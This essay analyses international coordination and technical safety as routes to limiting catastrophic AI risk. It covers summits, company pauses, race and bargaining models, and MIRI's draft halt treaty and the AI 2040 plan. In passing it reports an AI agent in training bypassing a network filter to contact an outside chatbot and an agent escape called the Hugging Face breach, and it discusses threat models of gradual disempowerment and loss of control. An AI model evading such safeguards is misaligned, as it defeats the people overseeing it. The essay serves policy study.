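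They have some leverage, because American companies want to sell to them. The European Union already uses it. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable models sold there, including American ones, to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act sets a binding standard across 27 countries, but it doesn't limit how capable models can be. If more signatories adopted similar rules, they could make access to their markets depend on compliance, somewhat as the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs. The threat would be weaker, since a company could still build a dangerous system and not sell it there.

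Worldwide bodies have so far only discussed AI governance. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI at all, according to Stan. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

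### What the companies have agreed

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. This shared standard is loose, because each company chooses its own levels and judges its own compliance.

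The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 wanted the US government to have the means to slow AI down, but they did not ask it to do so yet. Their signatures did not commit their employers to anything.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had signed the letter, went further in a 12 September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right" (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch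 Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

The exchange partly answers Katja Grace's question about what would stop a handful of chief executives from agreeing to pause. At least one of them doesn't think they need to. The others agreed on the goal, but the only firm promise was to give evaluators access. Those evaluators could one day verify a limit, but no limit exists yet. Rival companies that agreed to slow down could also face an antitrust case in the United States, which is another reason to involve the government.

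On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It is another shared standard, but it is weaker than the EU's and applies in only one country.

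### Pauses by one company at a time

Several companies paused some of their work this summer, but each acted alone. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September an agent in training bypassed a filter and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training and use of its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

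These pauses don't count as coordination, because each company was fixing its own problem and no rival had promised to wait. On 30 September, within days of OpenAI's second pause becoming public, Google announced a new flagship model. A company that pauses alone loses some of its lead, and there is a limit to how much it will give up. In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

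Still, the pauses are useful evidence for anyone hoping to arrange a joint one, because they show that a leading company can stop important work for a few weeks without collapsing. They provide little evidence about a halt of several years, which would test investors' patience far more.

### The older regimes on the same scale

The table gives the year each step took effect and, in brackets, the number of years since governments first held talks on the problem. For AI, the count starts with the Bletchley summit, the first large meeting of governments on the risks of the most capable systems.

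| | Ozone layer | Climate change | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk | 1977 | 1988 | 1946 | 2023 |
| Notification | 1988 (11) | 1994 (6) | 1963 (17) | Agreed in 2026 (3), perhaps not yet working |
| Shared standards | 1989 (12) | 1995 (7) | 1957 (11) | 2024 (1), mostly voluntary |
| Verified limits | 1989 (12) | 2008 (20), some industrialised countries | 1963 (17) for some tests, 1972 (26) for missile launchers | None |
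| Enforced halt | 1996 (19), CFCs in industrialised countries | None | None | None |

Some entries are matters of judgment, such as counting the climate convention's emissions reports as notification and the founding of the IAEA as the first shared nuclear standard. The dates also show that states can skip a step and return to it later, and that agreed limits can lapse, as Kyoto's caps and the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads have.

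International coordination on AI has moved through the first steps faster than coordination on nuclear weapons did. Those steps required little sacrifice, so the speed is only mildly encouraging. In the older cases, verified limits took 12 to 26 years. AI would have verified limits in 2035 at the pace of the ozone talks, or in 2049 at the pace of the missile talks. Researchers have drafted treaties to halt AI development, which could shorten the negotiations, but neither the US nor the Chinese government has proposed such a treaty.

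### Will it take a crisis?

In an essay written before the July breach, Chatham House, a British think tank, argued that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. It cited the Chernobyl disaster and the 2008 financial crisis, where experts had long understood the risks but governments acted after the damage was done.

The nuclear record supports this up to a point. In September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, states adopted a convention requiring them to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to the Moscow–Washington hotline the following June. A treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground followed in August 1963. It set a real limit, and it came quickly partly because diplomats had been negotiating over tests since 1958. It covered only tests that each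 side could detect from outside. Chatham House likewise stresses that what follows a crisis depends on the preparation before it.

The Hugging Face breach fits one of the crises that Chatham House imagined, a failure that exposes a gap between assumed and actual human control, so its consequences partially test the argument. The leaders of the 20 countries cited the breach in their declaration, and the UN's scientific panel on AI said it had exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards, according to The Tribune. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, thinks the breach makes communication between the two powers more vital. It also gave negotiators a concrete example of what an incident channel might be for.

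It did not create the dialogue, which Trump and Xi had agreed on in May. It also did not loosen the chip restrictions or persuade Washington to accept international rules. Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins" at the November press conference where he announced the guardrails. Domestic problems may have done as much to change his position on guardrails. By then, a growing number of technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, according to KJZZ.

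A defender of the crisis view can reply that the breach was too small, since it killed nobody and OpenAI dealt with it within weeks. That may be right, but defenders could say the same after any crisis that fails to produce a treaty, which makes the view hard to test. The view also offers little comfort about AI, because an accident with superintelligence might not leave the world's governments in place to learn from it, as Chernobyl did.

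### Is this close to the limit?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. In remarks reported by VOA, he argued that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The United States doesn't want to give up its lead, and China doesn't want to make that lead permanent. The same difficulty helped delay limits on missiles until the Soviet Union had nearly caught up with the United States.

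November's results fit McGuire's view fairly well. The two governments announced no major breakthrough at the Shenzhen talks, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day, Bessent and Trump added only the oral understanding about military decisions and the promise of guardrails. But McGuire's explanation applies best to limits that would fix the two countries' relative positions. Rivalry is much less of an obstacle to reporting accidents, because a government gives up little of its lead by admitting that an AI agent has escaped. It would therefore be a poor excuse if the channel still had no definition of an incident by the end of 2027.

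## Would either coordination or technical safety be enough alone?

If agreements on AI stay as weak as they are now, humanity's safety will depend on technical work succeeding without much help from them. If technical work stalls, it will depend on an agreement far stronger than any that governments have discussed. People who worry about AI have long disagreed about which of these situations humanity could survive.

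### "Necessary and sufficient"

In March 2018, according to LessWrong's *Grants & Fundraising Opportunities*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano posted an offer to fund people who might work on alignment. In the comments, David Krueger wrote that improving social institutions seemed more important at the time than technical work for reducing existential risk from AI. He called strong global coordination "necessary and sufficient", and thought technical safety was plausibly neither. Someone, apparently Rob Bensinger of MIRI, replied that a technical solution was clearly necessary, while strong coordination before AGI arrived was helpful but not required.

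Something is necessary for a good outcome if the outcome can't happen without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the outcome. Krueger argued that coordination is necessary because today's institutions aren't designed for superintelligent actors and people might not develop better ones quickly enough, so a technical solution might not suffice. Bensinger replied that this was weaker than what people usually mean by "necessary". He was right, because if a technical solution *might* fail without coordination, this shows only that coordination *might* be necessary.

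Krueger argued that coordination is sufficient because a world that could agree never to build AGI could keep that agreement as a backup plan while researchers worked on technical safety for as long as they needed. He admitted that this much coordination was a long shot, and Bensinger considered it unrealistic. Bensinger also expected that Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, would say that never building AGI would itself be an existential catastrophe because so much value would be lost. Krueger more or less accepted this point.

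He may have conceded too much, because an existential catastrophe has to be permanent. People without AGI could still cure diseases and end poverty, perhaps with the help of narrower AI, and their grandchildren could lift the ban if they found a way to build AGI safely. The loss would be permanent only if nobody could ever lift the ban, so the objection is strongest against a world government powerful enough to enforce one forever, and weak against a halt of a few decades.

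The argument that technical work is necessary was simpler. Bensinger quoted Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody knew how to build a safe AI, so it made little difference who built one first. If someone did find out how, a leading company might build a sufficiently aligned AGI and use it to save the world. Bensinger found this much more plausible than Trump, Putin and Xi establishing a permanent and otherwise utopian world government without AGI. A treaty that delayed AGI by five years would have been a fairer comparison, because he was comparing a fairly ordinary technical success with the most extreme form of coordination.

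The two also disagreed about where effort would achieve more. Bensinger expected that reducing existential risk by 5% would be much harder through coordination than through technical work, so he advised people equally suited to both to choose technical work. His judgment about priority doesn't depend on which approach is necessary. MIRI itself now favours a halt.

### The four combinations

Each kind of work can succeed or fail, which gives four possible worlds. The table sets out what each side's arguments imply about them.

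| | Krueger's view | Bensinger's view |
|---|---|---|
| Strong coordination and a technical solution | Goes well | Goes well |
| Strong coordination, no technical solution | Safe while the agreement lasts, which leaves time for research | Unlikely to come about, so no realistic substitute for a technical solution |
| A technical solution, no strong coordination | May end badly, because institutions can't cope | Can end well if a careful developer leads |
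| Neither | Catastrophe is likely | Catastrophe is likely |

Some people think that complete success at either coordination or technical safety would mostly be enough. Governments competent enough to prevent anyone from building AGI could probably solve many other problems too. And if researchers could make an AI do exactly what they wanted, they would probably choose something most people could live with.

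The second half of this view requires trusting whoever controls the first superintelligence to give up nearly unlimited power or use it kindly. Optimists answer that even an ordinary person would share when there is plenty for everyone. A more cautious proposal is to put a small team in charge, overseen by a committee that reports to the public. But the company would have to agree to this and someone would have to enforce it, so it amounts to coordination on a smaller scale.

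A safety method has no effect until developers use it, so "a technical solution" in the table must mean one that the relevant developers use.

A complete method for building safe AI systems, cheap enough that everyone uses it, would go a long way towards guaranteeing humanity's survival, although it is about as remote as perfect coordination. Advocates of coordination sometimes argue that enough coordination would guarantee survival, while no amount of progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, would do the same. This is true but proves little, because interpretability is only one part of technical safety. The fair comparison is between coordination and the complete method.

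### When aligned systems compete

*MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* describes how disaster could follow even if alignment succeeds and every AI system does what its owner wants. Several governments or companies would control their own AGIs and use them to pursue existing rivalries with new weapons. Nobody knows how deterrence would work among actors who could each invent entirely new capabilities at any time.

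Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classify delegation to AI by the number of people and systems involved. In single/single delegation, one person, or one group acting as a unit, delegates a task to one AI system. Most alignment research is about this case. In multi/multi delegation, many people with different aims rely on many systems, which also affect one another. A method that works perfectly for each pair of owner and system may still leave the whole arrangement unsafe, just as cars that obey their drivers can still collide.

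ARCHES examines how 29 directions for technical research could help or harm humanity's chances of survival. Some concern relations among several people or systems, such as how several parties could share control over whether a program runs. The report also lists social conditions that could lead to disaster, including unsafe development races and an economy that no longer needs human workers. It warns that none of the research directions is guaranteed to help if people deploy the results carelessly. The report therefore supports Krueger's doubt that technical safety is sufficient, but it also broadens the range of problems that technical work can address.

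Critch gave a more detailed story in 2021, the "Production Web". Companies hand more and more of their management to AI because those that do grow faster. The automated companies trade mainly with one another and become so productive that stopping them would do too much damage. Eventually they use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as clean water. This can begin without any company's AI turning against its owners.

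Christiano disagreed with the lesson. He thought that people always cooperate to solve some other problem, so one can ask whether it is better to improve cooperation or to work on that problem directly. He expected good single/single alignment to mostly resolve the problem in Critch's story, where companies give up some alignment to compete and end up with machines that neglect human needs. If alignment put them at less of a competitive disadvantage, they would give up less of it. He also thought that reasonably well-aligned AI systems would face much the same coordination problems as people, so it would usually be better to study and improve existing institutions.

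Christiano's argument works well where competition leads people to use worse-aligned systems, but less well where the systems are aligned and their owners want incompatible things. If two governments claim the same island, the "other problem" is the dispute, and working on it directly means getting them to settle it. Good advice from an aligned AI would not always be enough either. In the earlier example of fifty countries and their emissions, every country could understand why nobody was making cuts and still have no reason to cut alone.

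Critch agreed that work on human institutions was valuable but thought Christiano underestimated what technical work could do for them. His example was the smart contract, a program that carries out a deal automatically once its conditions are met. Two parties who distrust each other can read the program beforehand and see what it will do. Critch said this technology would not save the world. An agreement between two armies would also be much harder to automate, because a program can transfer digital money by itself but can't check that a general has withdrawn his troops.

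### How bargaining could fail

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Stefan Torges argues that catastrophic bargaining failures are an existential risk that successful alignment doesn't sufficiently address. The bargaining parties could be AI systems, or people and AI systems acting together.

For example, two countries might each instruct an aligned AI to negotiate a fair division of a valuable resource. One system takes fairness to mean equal shares and asks for 50%. The other divides by population and asks for 70%. The claims add up to 120%, so one side has to give way. But each system has learned that a negotiator who gives way will be exploited next time, so each has committed itself to fight rather than accept less. The two countries go to war even though both systems do what their owners intended.

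AI systems clever enough to threaten each other may still fail to find a compromise. Intelligence helps, because a clever system can see that war wastes things both sides could have shared. But it can also see the advantage of committing to a tough demand before the other side does, as when a driver in a game of chicken throws away the steering wheel. If both drivers do this at once, they crash. Torges concludes that developers can't safely leave this problem to the systems they build.

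Torges thinks the developers themselves are better placed to solve the problem, though he isn't certain they would succeed. One plausible reason is that they can agree on how to settle disputes before anyone knows who will benefit. They could build separate but compatible systems, or build a single system together. Torges considers the joint system preferable from an altruistic point of view. However, rivals who barely trust each other to report accidents would find it hard to arrange. Compatible systems seem more realistic, since agreeing on a common rule for dividing things requires much less of both sides.

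Competition can also undermine alignment after developers achieve it. Krueger imagines an aligned system that offers to build its owner a more powerful successor, with only a 90% chance that the successor will be aligned. A cautious owner would refuse, but one who expected to lose to a rival might accept, and the rival might then do the same. After seven such steps at the same odds, the chance that every successor was aligned would be about 48% (0.9⁷). The first system would have been honest about the danger at every step. Krueger therefore doubts that alignment solves what he and others call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy and the state as machines take over their roles.

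These arguments show that technical safety alone is not always enough, but they don't show that it usually fails. Two countries with aligned AI might settle their disputes peacefully, as nuclear powers mostly have. A world where each government can control its own AI also has far better prospects than one where nobody can.

### How much of each is enough?

Both sides of the 2018 exchange spoke as if coordination and technical safety either succeed or fail. Each is really a matter of degree, which is easier to see if we measure the safety tax in months. Suppose the outcome is safe whenever

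lead time + months won by agreement ≥ safety tax

In the following example, which is invented, the leading developer is 6 months ahead of its rivals. (That is within Greenblatt's range for a company with only its own head start.)

| Safety tax | Lead time | Months still missing | What would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | 0 | Technical work alone |
| 9 months | 6 months | 3 | A short agreement among the leading developers |
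| 120 months | 6 months | 114 | A halt of nine and a half years |

If making AI safe takes an extra 4 months, Bensinger is right that a careful leading developer can manage without a treaty. If it takes an extra 120 months, no company could delay for long enough, and Krueger is right that strong coordination is necessary. People who argue about whether coordination is necessary may therefore disagree mainly about how much extra time safety will take.

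Technical progress can replace an agreement when the gap is small. If researchers cut the 9-month tax by a third, to 6 months, the leader could absorb it without an agreement. When the gap is large, progress may not close it, but it can shorten the pause that an agreement has to secure. Cutting the 120-month tax by 90%, to 12 months, would shorten that pause from nine and a half years to six months. Several companies have already paused part of their work for a few weeks, but nobody has tried anything close to a nine-and-a-half-year halt.

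We don't know the tax in advance. If the three figures were equally likely, a leader acting alone would have a one-in-three chance of safety. An agreement that added 3 months would raise that to two in three. Extending it to five years would add nothing more, because the largest tax would take the full 114 months to cover. With a smoother spread of possible taxes, every extra month would help a little. Still, the example suggests that a short pause may help a great deal, even though it would be useless in the worst case.

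The inequality leaves out what happens after the leader finishes. In the 4-month case, the leader has built a safe system with 2 months to spare, but its rivals will soon have powerful systems too and may not have done the extra safety work. The leader has to protect the world from those systems, share its methods, or persuade its rivals to stop. If none of this works, the world is still in danger even though the leader's own system is safe. A safety method that takes so little time that even a careless rival would adopt it is therefore worth more than one that only the leader has time to use.

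It also counts each month of agreement as a month of safety work, which may be too much or too little. During a halt, researchers might lack the more capable models they need to study and get only half as much done. The 3-month gap would then take 6 months to close. But a halt could also free engineers who would otherwise be making systems more powerful, and some of them could work on safety instead.

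### A race in which only the winner's caution counts

The safety-tax example assumes that the leader chooses to spend its lead on safety. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used a simple model to study how much safety developers would choose if each wanted to be first.

1. Several teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum. Every number in that range is equally likely.
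2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so the team's speed is its capability minus its safety.
3. The fastest team builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that there is no disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 causes a disaster 30% of the time.
4. Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its enmity. With an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. With an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

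In one case of the model, two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose a safety level of 0.5, half of all victories end in disaster, so a victory is worth 0.5 to the winner on average. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 51%, which gains it about 0.005. But in the 50% of cases where it would have won anyway, disaster is now one percentage point more likely, which loses it about 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team wants to change its safety level. This is the model's equilibrium, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

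In general, ignorant teams choose a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of the number of teams and their enmity, up to a limit of 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A higher maximum capability means more safety, because winning then depends more on skill and less on taking risks.

If each team learns its own capability but not its rivals', a weak team cuts safety to stay in the race, and a stronger one also holds back on safety because it doesn't know how far ahead it is. With two teams and the same enmity and maximum capability as before, each chooses a safety level of half its capability. Even the strongest possible team takes no more care than it would if it didn't know its own capability, and the average chance of disaster rises to 67%.

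The next table applies the model's formulas to four cases. In the last case, a given level of safety causes half as much slowdown, which has the same effect as doubling the maximum capability.

| Case | Chance of disaster if teams don't know their own capability | If each team knows its own |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, half the enmity | 0% | 56% |
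| Two teams, full enmity, safety half as costly | 0% | 33% |

In this model, lower enmity roughly represents what diplomacy could achieve without a binding agreement, and a lower burden of safety represents what technical work could achieve. Both reduce the danger. When teams know their own capability, halving the burden of safety helps more than halving the enmity, but neither removes the danger completely. The percentages are not forecasts, and halving each quantity may not take the same effort.

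If every team can see everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.2. If the leader took more care, the second team could overtake it by taking less, and would rather risk disaster than lose. If friendlier relations halved the enmity, the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.4, because the second team would have less to gain by overtaking.

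The model gives little reason to avoid inspections that come with an enforceable treaty, even though inspectors would reveal how capable each developer is. Extra knowledge can increase the danger in the model, but the teams there cannot make agreements, so they can use what they learn only to decide how much risk to take. Governments that could inspect one another and punish cheating would use the same knowledge to hold rivals to a limit. The model gives more reason for caution about publishing a ranking of companies by capability when no limit exists.

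Several other assumptions make the race in the model more dangerous. The winner takes everything, nobody can punish a careless team before it finishes, and safety work always slows a team down. In practice, some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. Another assumption, that every team knows exactly how risky its own system is, makes the race in the model safer. Real developers may be overconfident, and the most overconfident team is the most likely to cut back on safety and win.

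### When cheaper safety leads to more risk

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, making safety easier to achieve never makes things worse. Chance determines each team's capability, so a team can't use a new safety method to build something more ambitious. Real companies can, so an engineer who finds a way to contain a dangerous system may persuade her employer to build a more dangerous one.

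Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues allow for this in their safety-performance tradeoff model. Each developer decides how much to spend on performance and how much on safety. Better performance raises the developer's chance of winning the race but makes its safety spending less effective, since a more powerful system is harder to control. A disaster harms everyone. A discovery that makes safety cheaper makes any given system safer, but it also makes a more powerful system worth the risk. If the second effect is larger, the discovery increases the chance of disaster.

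A much simpler game, with invented numbers, shows how that can happen. Two developers each choose between a cautious design with a 2% risk of disaster and a fast design with a 40% risk. A fast design always beats a cautious one, and if both choose the same design, each has an even chance of winning. Each developer values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's at 0.5 and a disaster at 0.

If both developers choose the cautious design, each has an expected payoff of 0.735, which is the 98% chance of avoiding disaster multiplied by 0.75, the average payoff from winning and losing. A developer that switched to the fast design would be sure to win but would avoid disaster only 60% of the time, so its expected payoff would fall to 0.60. Neither developer switches because of this, and the risk of disaster stays at 2%.

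If researchers now halve the fast design's risk, to 20%, switching to it becomes worth 0.80, so both developers switch. The risk of disaster rises from 2% to 20%, and each developer's expected payoff is only 0.60. Neither can do better by going back to the cautious design alone, because its rival would then be certain to win with the fast one, leaving it with 0.40. An agreement to use only the cautious design would make both better off, but each would have a reason to break it. Making the fast design safer has therefore made coordination more necessary.

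Even better safety methods would eventually solve the problem. If the fast design's risk fell to 1%, both developers would race, but the world would still be safer than when they were cautious. In this game, when the risk is between about 2% and 26%, the developers are tempted to race even though doing so makes the world less safe.

Economists call this behaviour risk compensation, and they have argued about it since Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Peltzman claimed that American safety rules for cars had saved no lives overall, because better-protected drivers took more risks. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) later found that seat belts reduced deaths, and found no significant evidence that drivers who wore them drove more dangerously. People seem to offset less of the safety gain than Peltzman thought. AI developers might offset more of it, because a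 company could gain an entire market by taking more risks, while a driver usually gains only a few minutes by speeding.

How much this matters depends on whether fear is holding developers back. If both developers in the game distrust each other, they may choose the fast design even when its risk is 40%. A cautious developer facing a fast rival can expect only 0.30, but 0.45 if it also chooses the fast design. When both are already racing, the new method halves the risk without changing what they do. The leading AI companies are closer to this situation than to mutual caution, so for now better safety methods probably make the world safer. But the pauses of last summer suggest that fear still restrains these companies at times, and a method that made them feel safe too early could remove that restraint.

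## What is the case for putting coordination first?

The most common argument for putting coordination first is that if alignment takes longer to solve than superintelligence takes to build, an agreement will have to delay superintelligence until alignment is solved. Some advocates argue instead that better coordination could also reduce the danger from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and climate change. Others say that humanity should control the dangerous technologies it already has before it builds another.

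### How MIRI changed its mind

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has reversed its strategy twice. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It began a large new research programme in 2017, but in December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's leader, wrote that this push had "largely failed".

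In 2023 MIRI began prioritizing policy and communication over research. Its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* attributes the change partly to lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. One reason for this pessimism was that the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. MIRI had also gained some hope in governments, because the public and policymakers had responded better than expected to warnings about extinction. At a forum in the US Senate, for example, the majority leader had opened by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday.

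The update calls policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but rates every other plan MIRI's staff knew of as even less likely to work. MIRI wanted governments to agree on a halt, and its fallback was to build an "off switch" that they could use later.

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed in a footnote to the same document. She accepted that a push on policy could help in the short term, but thought MIRI's comparative advantage was research. She wanted more technical work that regulators could use, such as finding out which measurements a safety standard should rely on. She expected persuading AI companies and building a scientific consensus to achieve more over the following one to three years than hoping for substantial regulation. Nearly three years later, no international agreement limits what AI anyone may build, so her caution about regulation looks reasonable. MIRI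 also did some of what she recommended by starting a team for the technical side of AI regulation, with Thiergart as one of its first two members, according to Stewart in MIRI's newsletter.

MIRI has since become more insistent. At the end of 2024, it called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspended the most advanced AI research. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI's technical governance team drafted a treaty. A version of it appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

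The failure of MIRI's own research is weak evidence that alignment cannot be achieved. A commenter on MIRI's update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions. The commenter added that physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein's work on relativity made rapid progress without it.

But the argument from time can hold even if alignment is solvable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time but that the current path won't allow enough, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. His view supports an agreement better than the view that alignment is nearly impossible, because a treaty might hold for ten or twenty years but probably wouldn't last three centuries.

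### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes in detail what a halt would require. The United States and China would lead it and try to bring in every other country. The draft estimates that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the delay would be perhaps a couple of years.

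The main limit applies to training, the process that gives an AI model its abilities. Developers could not train a model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. They would need approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could train smaller models freely. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as many operations as the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, and narrow systems such as self-driving cars would be exempt from the research restrictions.

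A limit on operations would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. The draft cites an estimate that the number needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. The draft therefore bans research that would make general AI more capable, though it acknowledges that banning research is normally a bad idea.

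To check compliance, governments would find existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and follow new chips from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s (a widely used AI chip; 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility, and inspectors would verify what the chips were doing. Research is harder to monitor than chips, but by the draft's estimate only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, so governments could interview them.

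Enforcement would begin with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, members could "disrupt" a project by other means, which the draft compares to past interventions against states that broke arms-control agreements. This could be the most dangerous part of the proposal, since an attack on a nuclear power's data centre could start a war.

The halt could last for decades. The draft leaves the conditions for ending it open, but suggests several:

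- Alignment researchers have a record, over years, of solving the problems they set out to solve.
- Experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- Any further development takes place in a cautious project under global monitoring.

The draft also argues that governments should not wait until the danger is clearer, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control every computer that could run it, as well as the far fewer places that could train a new one.

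### Plan A

The best-known alternative is *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, which the non-profit AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story about an agreement called Plan A. In the story, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project presents the story as a recommendation, not a prediction.

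Plan A begins with a temporary pause in training. The two governments declare where their chips are and move them to data centres that each side can audit. After long negotiations, training resumes under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise together. Companies must publish their algorithms so everyone can see what the others are doing, but they keep the trained models private.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains its estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5% and used them as dangerously as it could, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet but would take only one or two years to develop.

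Each side would lose much of its computing power by breaking the agreement, according to the extracts in *A short summary of AI 2040*. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese computers, and China would destroy the machines first. China could likewise move to seize the American ones.

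The ceiling would stop rising in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the most brilliant humans. Developers would confine these systems to secure data centres, watch them closely and put huge numbers of them to work on alignment. MIRI's team thinks this would be an irresponsible gamble, because the first systems might not be clever enough to solve alignment and cleverer ones might be too dangerous to use.

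Plan A seriously considers a complete stop, which it calls Plan S. It says people should prefer Plan S if they expect the agreement to be stable and think more capable systems would add danger without helping much with safety. Its main reason for preferring its own plan is that a complete stop would plausibly collapse within a decade or so and restart the race.

The nuclear record suggests that an agreement would last slightly longer, since treaties limited long-range American and Russian weapons for most of the three decades before February 2026. But those treaties let each side keep thousands of warheads. A complete stop to AI development would require both countries to give up the technology they most want, so it might well not last as long.

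### Would governments agree?

MIRI concedes in its draft that the political will for a halt does not exist. It expects this to change once leaders understand the risk, because even a 10% chance of extinction should persuade them. But a leader who accepts that figure may still want to race if winning looks much better than shared restraint.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, try to answer such a leader. The usual reason for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, racing is also extremely dangerous, because a rival about to lose would have reason to start a war, and the winner might lose control of something powerful enough to defeat any army. This argument works well against people who expect superintelligence soon. It has less force with a president who regards AI as a valuable but ordinary industry and sees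 little reason either to race for superintelligence or to ban it.

Even if the American and Chinese governments shared the fear, they might not find terms that suited both. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by offering access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. If the agreement preserved the American lead instead, Beijing would see it as a way to hold China back. American companies would probably object too. Plan A predicts strong opposition from the leading ones, although several of their chief executives now say the industry should pace itself.

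*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises two more problems. China may not think it needs rescuing, since the essay puts the American lead at only about eight months and China is ahead in batteries, robots and electricity. Plan A also says little about how the two governments would settle disputes. In one scene they disagree about a risky new training method, and the two presidents shout and bargain until they agree to ban it. The essay compares this unfavourably with nuclear deterrence, where radar can show whether missiles are in the air. A government deciding whether to wreck its rival's data centres would have to depend on experts who disagree about whether a system is dangerous.

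Kokotajlo replied that whichever country is behind will have more reason to want a deal, and that even a loosely structured agreement would be better than the present race. He invited critics to propose better rules. His reply reasonably defends Plan A's direction, but a treaty that lets each side cripple the other's economy needs those rules before anyone signs it.

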